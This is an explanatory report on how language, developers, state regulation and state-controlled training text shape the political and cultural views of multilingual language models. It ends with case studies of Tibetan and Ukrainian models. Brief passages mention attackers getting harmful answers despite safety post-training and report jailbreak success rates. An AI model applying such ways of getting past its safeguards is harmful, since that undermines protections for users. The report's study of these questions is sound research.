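In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) compared the answers that OpenAI's GPT gave in Chinese and English, then did the same with ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They used two concepts from cultural psychology, social orientation and cognitive style. Social orientation is interdependent if people see themselves mainly as members of groups, and independent if mainly as individuals. Cognitive style is holistic if people attend to context and relationships, and analytic if they attend to separate objects and categories. For example, when asked which two of a train, a bus and a railway track belong together, a holistic thinker would tend to pick the train and the track, and an analytic thinker the train and the bus.

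Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese and more independent and analytic ones in English, matching the differences psychologists have reported between Chinese and American people. Sun and Wang (2025) dispute this result in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. The result also comes from only two models and two languages, so it is hard to know how far the pattern extends.

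A larger study found that changing the language does change the answers, but often not towards the views of the people who speak it. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, gave ten models 63 items from two international surveys in 11 languages. The models included systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, mostly from 2024. The preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), describes four versions of each question:

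| Language of the question | Perspective requested |
|---|---|
| Local | None |
| Local | A human being |
| Local | A person of a named nationality |
| English | A person of a named nationality |

The researchers repeated each combination 12 times and collected 332,640 answers. Many earlier studies asked questions without specifying a perspective, but the researchers dropped this version from most of their analysis because the models switched between answering as people and answering as software. When asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", since it has no need for leisure.

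The answers changed about as much with the language as with the requested nationality, but naming a nationality brought them closer to the real survey results than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. In every case, the answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models were neutral on most subjects and fairly progressive on social tolerance. Models from Chinese companies showed the same pattern as the rest.

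The figures for individual questions suggest why the match was poor. The table gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the countries' average answers divided by their mean. A higher number means the countries differ more.

| Question | People | Models, local language | Models, English with nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is abortion justifiable? | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
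| How important is leisure time? | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is it important to know about science in daily life? | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Overall, the models' answers varied across languages about as much as people's answers vary across countries, but often on different questions. People in different countries disagree strongly about abortion, but the models gave nearly the same answer in every language. On the importance of science, the models varied almost twice as much as people do.

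Survey translations may account for some of the variation. The English item on "having casual sex" became a question about sex outside marriage in the official Arabic version, and a person could easily answer the two differently. The models can also caricature a nationality. When answering as a Russian, Llama several times began with "Comrade", and when asked to imagine an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. A foreigner would be more likely than a Dutch writer to describe the Netherlands this way, which fits the idea that models learn about many cultures from outside them.

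Newer models haven't clearly become more responsive to language. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, its successor V3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 all closely matched American survey answers. None of them came near the Chinese answers, even when the questions were in Chinese or asked for a Chinese perspective. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adapted better to both countries. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.)

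These surveys cover family, religion, work and morality, which a government's press office may say little about. If state news is deleted from the training data, speakers of a small language will likely get a model that describes the government less favourably but keeps the same mostly Western views on everything else.

### The developer's views

On political subjects, the company that makes a model seems to matter more. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked them questions about 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported.

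To avoid asking a model for its opinions, the researchers first asked it to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the same model that description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1. They also labelled each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings for each of 61 labels.

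To find the main differences, they used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of scores varies most. The first direction ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. The second, which accounted for 11.3 per cent, separated critics of China from supporters of a world with several great powers and free markets. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end of the first direction, and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the conservative end.

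The developer's region made a similar difference. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively highly, while Russian models gave higher ratings to people sympathetic to Russia and critical of the European Union. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

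That last comparison changes the language and the developer together, so it can't separate their effects. The regional averages have the same problem to a lesser degree, because models from different regions didn't all answer in the same languages. Differences between companies in one country are better evidence, because the researchers held the language constant. In English, Google's Gemini rated people with progressive positions more highly than xAI's Grok did, while Grok gave higher ratings to defenders of national sovereignty. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen rated people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups more highly than other Chinese models did, while Baidu's model was more favourable to economic planning.

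Buyl and colleagues didn't try to find the causes. Companies choose different training text and different post-training, and either could produce these results. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a model with a different idea of "positive" could appear to have different politics.

Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China appeared during post-training, so removing state news from its corpus would probably not have prevented it. The preference also depended on which country China was compared with. In English, Qwen favoured China over the United States by 4.34 log-odds (about 77 to 1), but over Indonesia by only 0.78 (about 2 to 1). This looks as much like bias against Western-aligned countries as bias towards China, which one would not expect if the model had only learned to praise the Chinese government.

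In the same study, the French company Mistral's model was unfavourable to France in English (−1.46) and slightly favourable in French (+0.45). The English figure is unreliable because the model gave only about 9 per cent of its probability to the two permitted answers. Still, a developer in a democracy may also end up with a model that favours the developer's country when used in that country's language.

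### When the law chooses the values

China regulates the values of chatbots directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They also require developers to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. A company has an obvious reason to put the prohibition first when an accurate account would damage the country's image.

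China's rules affect what a model learns as well as what it may answer. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued detailed requirements for developers to check a source before collecting text from it, and to reject the source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", categories that include political offences. If 60 of 1,000 pages sampled from a news archive criticised the party in prohibited ways, the developer would have to exclude the whole archive. National standards for training data followed and took effect in November 2025. Even if a Chinese developer deleted all state news from a corpus, many of the state's critics would therefore still be missing from it.

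The United States has used its purchasing power instead. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets developers meet this requirement partly by disclosing the instructions and tests they use.

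China's rules reach much further than the American order. They apply to every chatbot offered to the public on the mainland, and they name the values a model must uphold. The American order covers only government purchases, so a company can still sell other models to everyone else. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological "dogma", so the neutrality it requires favors one side of an American political dispute. A company that prefers to maintain a single model may give users in other countries a model shaped by either set of rules, though those users had no say in them.

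Buyl and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They argue that neutrality requirements are open to political abuse because nobody can define neutrality well enough to enforce it. They would prefer that governments make companies disclose the choices that shape a model's politics and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. They also suggest that governments may want to support local models, particularly where people speak low-resource languages. Such support could give speakers more influence, but in a country with a controlled press it could also give the government direct control over the model.

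### Is any corpus neutral?

Buyl and colleagues draw on philosophers such as Antonio Gramsci and Michel Foucault, who held that what a society regards as neutral reflects who has power in it. On this view, every corpus has a standpoint, so a developer who deletes state news and keeps the BBC exchanges one standpoint for another. Buyl and colleagues also cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants opposing views to compete openly, and suggest that a variety of models with different politics could be healthy in the same way.

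The first part of this argument is right, as the parliament example shows. There is no natural mix of foreign, exile and official pages, so a developer can't avoid the choice by leaving the corpus alone. But that doesn't make all sources equally informative about what people in a country think or know. Readers can compare a newspaper that has a strong point of view with its rivals, but a government that silences its critics removes the sources they could compare it with.

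Careful reading can't make up for this, as a calculation shows. Suppose an archive contains 80 articles that favour a government and 20 that criticise it. If censors removed a fraction *d* of all the critical articles, writers must originally have produced 20/(1 − *d*) of them.

| Critical articles that censors removed | Critical articles originally written | Critical share of all articles written (%) |
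|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Half | 40 | 33 |
| Nine tenths | 200 | 71 |

The surviving archive is the same in all three cases. A model trained on it would learn that a fifth of the articles are critical, whether the true figure was 20 per cent or 71. More training or a better model wouldn't help, since nothing in the archive reveals *d*. Yang and Roberts compared two encyclopedias and found that such omissions can also change the associations a program learns for words like "democracy".

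Free media leave things out too. Newspapers ignore poor regions and unprofitable subjects, and foreign broadcasters miss most of what happens in a small country. These gaps can be as large as those that censors make, but other writers can fill them without risking prison, and they don't systematically protect the people in power. Where owners or advertisers do suppress criticism, a free press becomes more like a controlled one, so the difference between the two is partly a matter of degree.

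Evidence from outside the archive can sometimes show what is missing. Researchers have measured censorship of social media by saving posts before censors deleted them, and exiled or foreign reporters may cover a subject that the local press can't. These sources are therefore more valuable than their small number of pages suggests, but they can't supply the articles that people inside the country were afraid to write.

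Deleting the state's articles doesn't supply them either. In the example, it would leave only the 20 critical articles, so the model would learn that all writing about the government is critical, which would be wrong in all three cases.

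## What can a developer do with state text besides keeping or deleting it?

A developer can filter state text by website, wording or subject, train on it less often, label its source, offset it with other text, or correct the finished model. Most of the relevant experiments used toxic web pages or ordinary English text. They show how the methods work, but not how well they would work on state media.

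### What removing text costs

The scaling law from Longpre and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much deleting text increases a model's error. In that law, part of the error is a data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, which shrinks as the amount of text *D* grows. About a tenth of Uyghur pages come from state-controlled outlets. If a developer deletes a tenth of a language's text, the data term grows by a factor of $0.9^{-\beta}$, which is a 3.2 per cent increase when β is 0.3.

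Longpre and colleagues fitted β separately for six languages, though not for Uyghur. Hindi and Swahili had the least text of the six. The table shows how much the data term would rise for each if a developer deleted a tenth of the text:

| Training set-up | Hindi β | Rise (%) | Swahili β | Rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and text in one language | 0.39 | 4.2 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| Multilingual tokenizer, text in one language | 0.43 | 4.6 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
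| Multilingual tokenizer and text | 0.18 | 1.9 | 0.18 | 1.9 |

The total error rises by less, because the data term is only part of it. For a model with a billion parameters trained once on the 770 million Swahili tokens in MADLAD-400, the formula behind the first row gives an increase of about 2 per cent. These exponents are approximate, and all three Swahili formulas set the unavoidable error to zero, which can't be right.

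It matters more that the Uyghur share is a percentage of pages, while the scaling law uses tokens. If the average state article were twice as long as other pages, state-controlled outlets would supply 18.8 per cent of the tokens, and deleting them would raise the data term by 6.5 per cent. If it were half as long, the figures would be 5.5 and 1.7 per cent.

The law also treats all text in a language as interchangeable. In a small language, state outlets may supply much of the formal prose, including the usual words for a budget, a verdict or a treaty. A model trained without them might have almost the same average error but write a letter to a court in the informal style of web forums. A developer can check for this by measuring the model's error separately on news, legal and informal text.

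### Blocking websites

The simplest filter removes every page that comes from a website on a list. It needs almost no computation, and Li and colleagues have published a list of 1,183 web addresses with ratings of state control.

Blocking known government and news sites would remove little of the state-coordinated wording in Chinese, because only about 12 per cent of the pages with such wording were on those sites. It would delete 7.64 per cent of Chinese pages, about 38 for each matching page removed. The share of pages with state-coordinated wording would fall only from 1.64 to 1.56 per cent.

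Blocking may work better in a language where official text stays on a few official sites, but mistakes in the blocklist would also do more damage. In Uyghur, for example, blocking every outlet rated as state-controlled could delete Radio Free Asia's reporting along with the official press.

### Matching official wording

A developer could instead search for the state's wording and delete the pages that contain it, wherever they appear. The method Waight and colleagues used to count such pages would also work as a filter. It would remove 1.64 per cent of Chinese pages and raise the data term by less than 1 per cent.

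The developer has to choose how much overlap counts as a match. Waight and colleagues treated pages with a similarity score of at least 0.2 as matches, but used only pages scoring below 0.1 as ordinary web pages for comparison. A lower threshold catches more state text but also flags more ordinary pages by mistake.

The filter is particularly likely to delete criticism that quotes the government. Suppose an exile newspaper prints a 604-word article that quotes 154 words of a 504-word official announcement. The article contains 600 five-word runs and the announcement 500, and they share 150. The score is therefore 150/√(600 × 500), or 0.27, and the filter deletes the whole article, including the criticism. Cutting only the shared passage would keep the criticism but remove the words it comments on.

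Matching runs of five words misses translations and rewritten text. If an editor changes every fifth word, no run of five remains and the score is zero, although four fifths of the words are the same. The method also needs a large collection of known state text. Waight and colleagues had about 730,000 Chinese articles, but a developer working on Turkmen would have to build a collection first.

A filter based on meaning could catch some of the paraphrases. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) describes one for toxic text. Researchers wrote trigger phrases and used an existing language model to find documents that made those phrases likely. Models trained on the remaining text produced less toxic writing but did slightly worse on standard benchmarks. The paper suggests that developers could choose trigger phrases to reflect other values. With party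 slogans as triggers, the filter might find reworded propaganda, but it would probably also delete the sincere opinions of government supporters. The filter also requires a model that already works well in the language.

Developers' filters are often designed for purposes other than finding state text. For example, the safety filtering section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers duplicates, sexually explicit material and personal data. Removing near-duplicates would at least catch many complete reprints of a government script.

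### Keeping the language without the politics

State outlets also publish weather forecasts, match reports and court notices. A developer could delete only their political articles and keep the rest for its vocabulary and grammar. The Chinese figures support this approach, because pages about football and the weather matched scripted text less often than pages about leaders and institutions.

Sorting the articles requires a classifier, which will make some mistakes. Suppose 30,000 of 100,000 state articles are political, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. A developer who deletes everything flagged would remove 27,000 political articles and 3,500 non-political ones, but leave 3,000 political articles in the corpus. In a small language, those 3,000 could still be most of the available writing about the government.

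The line between political and harmless text is also unclear. A law against extremism may define ordinary religious practices as extremist, and a report on an Olympic medal may include thanks to the president. If the developer deletes political writing from every outlet, including those critical of the government, the model has to answer political questions from what it learned in other languages.

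Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 suggests that this filter wouldn't remove the whole effect. Training the model even on general Chinese web pages with little state wording made its answers somewhat more favourable to China.

### Using state text less often

Developers can train a model on some sources more often than others, as they already do with languages. MADLAD-400 has about 3,600 times as much English as Swahili, but Longpre and colleagues trained on only seven times as much English in their main multilingual mixture.

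A developer could do the same with sources. The table uses the earlier example of an invented language with 60 state pages and 40 other pages about its parliament. Its figures are based on the assumptions that state outlets supply a tenth of the language's text and that β is 0.3.

| Use of state text | State share of training on the parliament (%) | Rise in data term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as other text | 60 | 0 |
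| Half as often | 43 | 1.6 |
| A quarter as often | 27 | 2.4 |
| Never | 0 | 3.2 |

A developer can discard only some of the state pages, but the first pages discarded reduce the state's share less than later ones do. Discarding half of the state pages loses half as much text as deleting them all, yet achieves little more than a quarter of the reduction in the state's share.

In small languages, where models often train on the same text several times, a developer can do better by using the state pages once and all the others four times. The state's share of training on the parliament still falls to 27 per cent, but the model trains on every page at least once. It misses only the extra passes through the state text, which add less than the first.

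A cap on text from official websites, like a block on those sites, misses copies posted elsewhere. Limiting how often a passage can appear anywhere in the corpus would restrict those copies too, and would weaken the advantage that set phrases get from repetition. But the developer still has to choose the limit, and no calculation can determine what share of writing about a parliament should come from the government.

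### Labelling the source

A developer can keep all the text and label it by adding each document's source, such as a web address, to the start of the document during training. The model can then learn one set of proportions from pages labelled as Xinhua's and another from pages labelled as an exile newspaper's.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this with ordinary English web pages. They put the website's name before each document for the first 90 per cent of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten standard tests. A model trained without the names averaged 55.7 per cent after the same number of tokens, and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7.

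The final stage without labels was essential. A model trained only on labelled text scored 28.8 per cent on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7 per cent for the ordinary model. Scrambled addresses also worked as labels, which suggests that labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

The experiment also compared filtering with labelling. A model trained on pages chosen by a quality classifier averaged 56.0 per cent, slightly less than the model with labels. However, the same classifier had already filtered the whole corpus once, so the second round had less to remove. The result is weak evidence of how a filter for state text would perform, because that filter would have a different aim.

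Labels can also steer a model after training. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia website before common-sense questions, their model got 60.9 per cent right, compared with 53.6 per cent when they used the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

Without a label on the question, though, state text may influence the answer as much as before. Suppose all 60 state pages praise the parliament and all 40 others criticise it. A model trained on perfectly labelled pages would predict praise after a state label and criticism after any other. If the question has no label, the best prediction averages over the sources, giving praise a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the same as if the pages had never been labelled.

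To change the answer, the developer has to add a label to each user's question or leave the state pages out of the final, unlabelled stage of training. Leaving them out seems promising because models tend to retain more from later text. Gao and colleagues didn't test this option or study how labels interact with post-training.

### How much labels help with news

The closest test to state media is in *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), which used English-language news from four continents. It labelled each article with its web address, country and continent, then asked models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. A model passed if changing the country given with the question shifted its preference towards that country's right answer.

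| Model size | Passed, trained without labels (%) | Passed, trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4 | 24.1 |

Every one of these models was given the country's name with the question. Labels during training added only two or three points, so most of the larger model's success came from naming the country alongside the question. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

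When the researchers left out all the articles from one continent, the model was worse at predicting that continent's news, with or without labels. A label can therefore help a model separate Beijing's account of Xinjiang from Radio Free Asia's only if the corpus contains both.

The web address alone gave most of the benefit, and adding the country or continent changed little. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) likewise found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens performed as well as one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference to training speed. Gao and colleagues did report gains from topic labels, so the question isn't settled. Still, naming the outlet looks safer than using a general label such as "state-controlled". It also keeps Radio Free Asia separate from Xinhua, however each is rated that year.

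Labels can have a hidden cost when questions are short. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Labels identified the rules behind each string. The researchers then gave the models the start of a string without a label and counted how often they completed it grammatically:

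| Symbols supplied | Trained without labels (%) | Trained with full labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 | 0 |
| 10 | 83 | 74 |
| 25 | 82 | 83 |
| 50 | 83 | 82 |

The models trained with labels were worse at working out the rules from a short sample. Real language is far less rigid, so a chatbot is unlikely to fail this badly. But users often type short questions without naming a source, so developers should try such questions on models trained with labels.

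None of these experiments compared state-controlled outlets with independent ones or used a low-resource language. Labeling pages by web address would also misattribute copied text, so party slogans on a machine manufacturer's site would be labeled as the manufacturer's own words. A developer could use matched wording to correct the label instead of deleting the page.

### Can a model learn which source to trust?

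*Taken out of context* (2023) gives some evidence that a model can learn which source is more reliable. Researchers trained models on conflicting claims about invented chatbots from two named sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". They also added unattributed statements that agreed with one source more often than the other. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answer, even when only three quarters of the unattributed statements agreed with it.

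The same process could make state text more influential. If most unlabelled pages in a language repeat official wording, they will agree with the state news agency, and the agency will appear to be the reliable source. A developer would need enough independent text to show where the agency is wrong.

Labels could also help readers judge an answer. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), researchers gave each training document a unique code and trained models to cite the relevant code with an answer. A chatbot built this way could show that its description of an election came from a ministry. But if the ministry's text appears on hundreds of websites, the chatbot might cite a copy that doesn't mention the ministry.

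### Rewriting the text

A developer can also write the source into the text. "The parliament is the voice of the people" could become "The state news agency describes the parliament as the voice of the people." The model still learns the vocabulary, but it learns the government's position as a claim by the government.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did something similar with harmful web pages. They scored pages for harm and had a language model rewrite harmful ones to include an explanation. A page showing a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They also filtered the text, added examples of refusals and marked harmful passages with a special tag. As the finished model wrote an answer, software steered it away from continuations likely to lead to the tag.

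Together, these measures cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. Scores on standard tests didn't fall, but the model became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. The combined result doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed.

Rewriting state text with a model would be hardest in the languages that need it most. A model that writes Uyghur poorly would produce poor training text, and could add its own opinions and errors to every page. People could check a sample, but probably not a whole corpus.

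### Adding other text

A developer can also add independent text, which lowers the state's share and gives the model more of the language to learn from. With a β of 0.3, the data term would fall by 2.8 per cent if a language's corpus grew by a tenth.

A developer needs far more new text to dilute state text across a whole corpus than on a single subject. FineWeb-2 has about 166,000 Uyghur pages, so halving the state-controlled share of the Uyghur corpus would take another 166,000 pages from other sources. In the parliament example, 100 new independent articles would halve the state's share, from 60 to 30 per cent. A developer with a small budget should therefore commission or license articles on the subjects where official text dominates.

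Some of the material already exists. Someone could transcribe Radio Free Asia's recent podcasts and videos, and exile newspapers may have archives that crawlers never reached. Speech recognition makes more mistakes in languages with little training data, so fluent speakers would have to correct the transcripts.

Page counts probably understate how much independent text a developer needs to offset state text, because official phrases benefit from repetition and independent articles don't. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, 6,400 short pieces of scripted news changed a small model's answers, so a few thousand independent articles might also have a visible effect. But the researchers didn't test whether independent reporting could reverse the change.

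### Correcting the finished model

A developer can also leave the training text as it is and correct the model's answers in post-training. The developer can write examples of good answers to political questions, reward the model for similar ones, and check that its answers agree across languages. This costs far less than a new round of pretraining.

A developer might be able to use post-training to remove a model's preference, since post-training can have a large effect. In Bladon and Bent's study, it took Alibaba's Qwen from near neutrality to a strong preference for China.

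The correction may cover only the kinds of question in the examples. Maini and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model to avoid harmful answers without making it forget what it learned, and cite research in which attackers got those answers anyway. Waight and colleagues cite a similar finding, that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training text without damaging the model. They accept that extensive post-training could close the gap between languages, but say this would treat only a symptom.

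For example, a company might train its chatbot to say, in every language, that Turkmenistan's parliament has little independence. An auditor who asked about the parliament would then find no difference between languages. But a student who asked for an essay on the country's history might still get official phrases, because the model still associates those phrases with the subject. Many users make similar requests. Nearly half of the Chinese political conversations that Waight and colleagues sampled were requests for written work.

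A better audit would therefore include tasks that the company didn't use in post-training, such as writing essays, summarising news and completing unfinished sentences. If the model still portrays the government more favourably in the government's own language on those tasks, the correction has changed the model's direct answers but not the underlying association.

Some companies might prefer to translate every question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. That would make the answers nearly identical in every language, but the model would rely mainly on English sources and their assumptions. Mistakes like giving the American age for a vaccine dose to someone in another country could become more common.

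## How can a language community decide whether to include state text?

About seven million Tibetans live in China and perhaps 130,000 in exile, mostly in India, Nepal and North America. Exiles can publicly debate whether a model should learn from Chinese state news, but Tibetans in Lhasa could go to prison for what they said in such a debate. Exiles, who are roughly 2 per cent of the people affected, would therefore make any open decision about Tibetan training text.

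A community in this position can still make a defensible choice, but it needs to know where the text came from, test how the text affects a model, and give each group of speakers a say over the matters that group knows best.

### Who can speak for a language?

Beijing treats the regional authorities in Lhasa as the Tibetans' representatives, but exiles disagree. Lhamo Tso (ལྷ་མོ་མཚོ, 2026), in a *Tibet Times* article based on a talk by the monk and programmer Geshe Lobsang Monlam, describes Tibetans at home as living under another government's occupation and those abroad as having no state to support them. Exiles elect their own parliament, with seats for three historical provinces and five religious traditions. Some people still feel left out, including the Jonang, a smaller Buddhist school that has campaigned for its own seats.

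Many languages have a similar problem. Kazakh speakers live in both Kazakhstan and China, and Pashto speakers in both Afghanistan and Pakistan. Many Belarusian writers and journalists left Belarus after the 2020 protests.

A community can divide the decision among people with different kinds of knowledge. Fluent speakers anywhere can judge a model's grammar. People who deal with courts and hospitals in the language know which official terms they need. People whom state media have denounced, or their families, have the strongest claim over the text about them. Writers and broadcasters can decide whether to offer their own archives. The hardest question is how a model should describe the government. Exiles can speak freely about this, but that doesn't entitle them to answer for everyone else.

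### DeepZang

The Lhasa company Choknor launched DeepZang, a Tibetan chatbot and translator, on 16 March 2026. Its chairman, Tenzin Norbu, said it would be an authentic source on Tibetan culture, history and politics, "thereby preventing the dissemination of distorted ideologies and values", according to Tibetan Review's *China launches ‘World’s first Tibetan large language model’* (2026).

According to Sixth Tone's *China’s DeepZang AI Aims to Improve Tibetan Translation* (2026), Choknor trained DeepZang on nearly 70 million matched pairs of Tibetan and Chinese texts and more than 30,500 hours of speech. The company collected this material from sources including libraries, medical institutions and monasteries. It is unclear from this description how much of the text the government wrote, or whether a monastery could have refused to contribute. A collection of matched text this large probably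 includes many official translations, because Chinese laws, notices and party news regularly appear in both languages.

The company presents DeepZang mainly as a practical tool. Doctors who don't speak Tibetan use it with patients, traders use it to write contracts for yak sales, and local officials use it to draft reports. By October 2026 it had nearly 400,000 users. Claims about the time it saves are less reliable. Sixth Tone reports that a translation that once took two or three people 40 minutes now takes one person just over 10 minutes, while China Daily's *DeepZang empowers Xizang public services* (2026) gives just over 20 minutes for what seems to be the same comparison.

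*DeepZang, first AI model in Tibetan language, unveiled* (Guo and Palden Nyima, 2026) quotes a language teacher who praised the model's Tibetan but found it slow and "more like a search engine" than a teaching aid. Some users also ran into a paywall after a few questions. The article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, which would be unlikely to print complaints about the model's politics.

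The International Campaign for Tibet asked DeepZang political questions in Tibetan and published translations of five exchanges. When asked whether Tibet was historically part of China, DeepZang replied that it had been since ancient times and that China demands that the Dalai Lama give up separatism. When asked what "Tibet independence" means, it called the question sensitive and declined to answer. It also refused questions about the Tibetan national anthem and about protesters who set themselves on fire, telling the user to ask for "legally compliant content".

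The longest exchange is about the meaning of "Dalai Lama". The answer begins like an encyclopedia entry, tracing the title to a sixteenth-century Mongol king, and mentions the present Dalai Lama's Nobel Peace Prize. It then calls him a traitor to the motherland and "a hypocrite wearing a religious mask". One would expect this abrupt change of tone from a model that had learned set phrases from official text, but nobody outside Choknor can check whether this model did.

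This is an advocacy group's selection of examples, with no figures for how often DeepZang gave other answers and no comparison with other Chinese models. It is good evidence that DeepZang can give such answers, but weaker evidence of how it usually responds. The refusals, at least, are unsurprising. *全国首个！“DeepZang”藏语大模型探索弥合AI时代语言鸿沟新路子* (Du [杜], 2026) reports that DeepZang was the first Tibetan model to complete both of the Chinese internet regulator's registrations, for algorithms and for models. It therefore has to follow China's rules on political content, and would still have to if every state article were removed from its training data.

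### Monlam AI

Geshe Lobsang Monlam's research centre in Dharamsala, India, launched the main exile project, Monlam AI, in 2023, before DeepZang, so exiles reject the Chinese media's claim that DeepZang is the world's first Tibetan model. Tenzin Nyidon, in *China’s ‘first Tibetan AI’ claim contested as Dharamshala’s Monlam AI predates DeepZang*, also reports that the centre said in November 2025 that its chatbot, Melong, had overtaken Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Tibetan. That was the centre's own assessment, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it named.

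Phayul's *Monlam AI Studio unveiled at 4th Manifest of Tibetan IT research outfit* (2026) reports that the centre released a new version of Melong in November 2026, along with Monlam AI Studio. About 31,000 people use Melong each day, according to Radio Free Asia's *སྨོན་ལམ་མངོན་འགྱུར་ཐེངས་བཞི་པ།* (2026). Staff visited schools and monasteries to collect complaints, such as slow or poor answers, and say they have fixed about 90 per cent of the problems. They asked how well the software worked, and people can agree on that more easily than on what texts it should learn from.

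Monlam has a standpoint too. StratNews Global's *In Tibetan LLMs, It's Dharmshala's Monlam Vs China's DeepZang* notes that its website has a section called "Blessings and Guidance of our Gurus", with pictures of the Dalai Lama and other Buddhist figures. The project concentrates on Tibetan history, grammar and Buddhist texts, which would suit a monk better than a herder who needs help with an insurance form. Published accounts describe its material only in these general terms, and most come from exile media and Radio Free Asia, which aren't neutral in this dispute either. The International Campaign for Tibet calls Monlam more authentic than DeepZang but doesn't report any answers from Monlam to the same questions.

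Tibetans in China can't easily compare the two. The campaign group says China has banned access to Monlam's services.

### The largest Tibetan corpus

A third project shows how little outsiders may learn about a corpus even from a detailed technical paper. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2025; final version July 2026) describes 72 gigabytes of Tibetan text that the team assembled at Tianjin University and used to continue pretraining Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A survey of the field, *Tibetan Language and AI* (2025), calls this corpus the current backbone for training Tibetan models.

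| Source | Gigabytes | Share (%) | What the researchers disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private collections | 41.13 | 57 | Mainly books and classical works, from unnamed institutions |
| Machine translation | 17.46 | 24 | English educational text put through Google Translate, with the originals |
| Open datasets | 9.53 | 13 | Mostly web pages |
| New web crawl | 4.18 | 6 | 204,125 pages, mainly news, from unnamed sites |

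These figures conflict with another table in the paper, which divides the Tibetan text into 7.5 gigabytes of books and 64.8 of web pages. The three smaller sources total only 31.2 gigabytes, so at least 33.6 gigabytes of the private collections must count as web pages, although the researchers describe those collections as mainly books. The label "web pages" may cover everything that wasn't clearly a book, but it's still unclear what kind of text makes up nearly half the corpus.

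The number of crawled sites is also unclear, since the main text gives 55 and an appendix gives 45, and neither names the sites. *TiBERT* (2022), which describes an earlier Chinese model, names two of the 21 sites its text came from, Tibet People's Network and the website of Qinghai's provincial government. If the Tianjin team used similar news sites, much of its crawl would be state text.

The team also deleted every document that contained any word from a hand-made list of "sensitive terms", which the paper doesn't reproduce. A separate filter had already removed obscene and offensive language, so the second list may be political. If it includes the Dalai Lama's name, the filter would delete the Chinese government's attacks on him along with his own writings. A model trained on the remaining text might learn nothing about him from Tibetan sources, so its Tibetan answers about him would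 have to draw on Chinese or English ones.

Yang and colleagues promise to release the model, their tests and documentation of their data processing, but none of these would let a Tibetan reader look through the training text.

### Projects that filtered on purpose

Ukraine's Lapa model shows that a small team can be much more open. About 15 volunteers continued pretraining Google's Gemma 3 on 35 billion tokens and made removing Russian propaganda a priority. The project's leader, Yuriy Paniv, describes their method in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*. They started with false narratives that the fact-checkers at VoxCheck had already paired with rebuttals, and used other models to write similar pairs. They then trained a classifier on this material and discarded whatever it flagged in their corpus. In post-training, they used the pairs again to teach the model to answer such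 claims with facts. The Lapa LLM team has published its filtering methods and about 25 datasets, so critics can look for mistakes.

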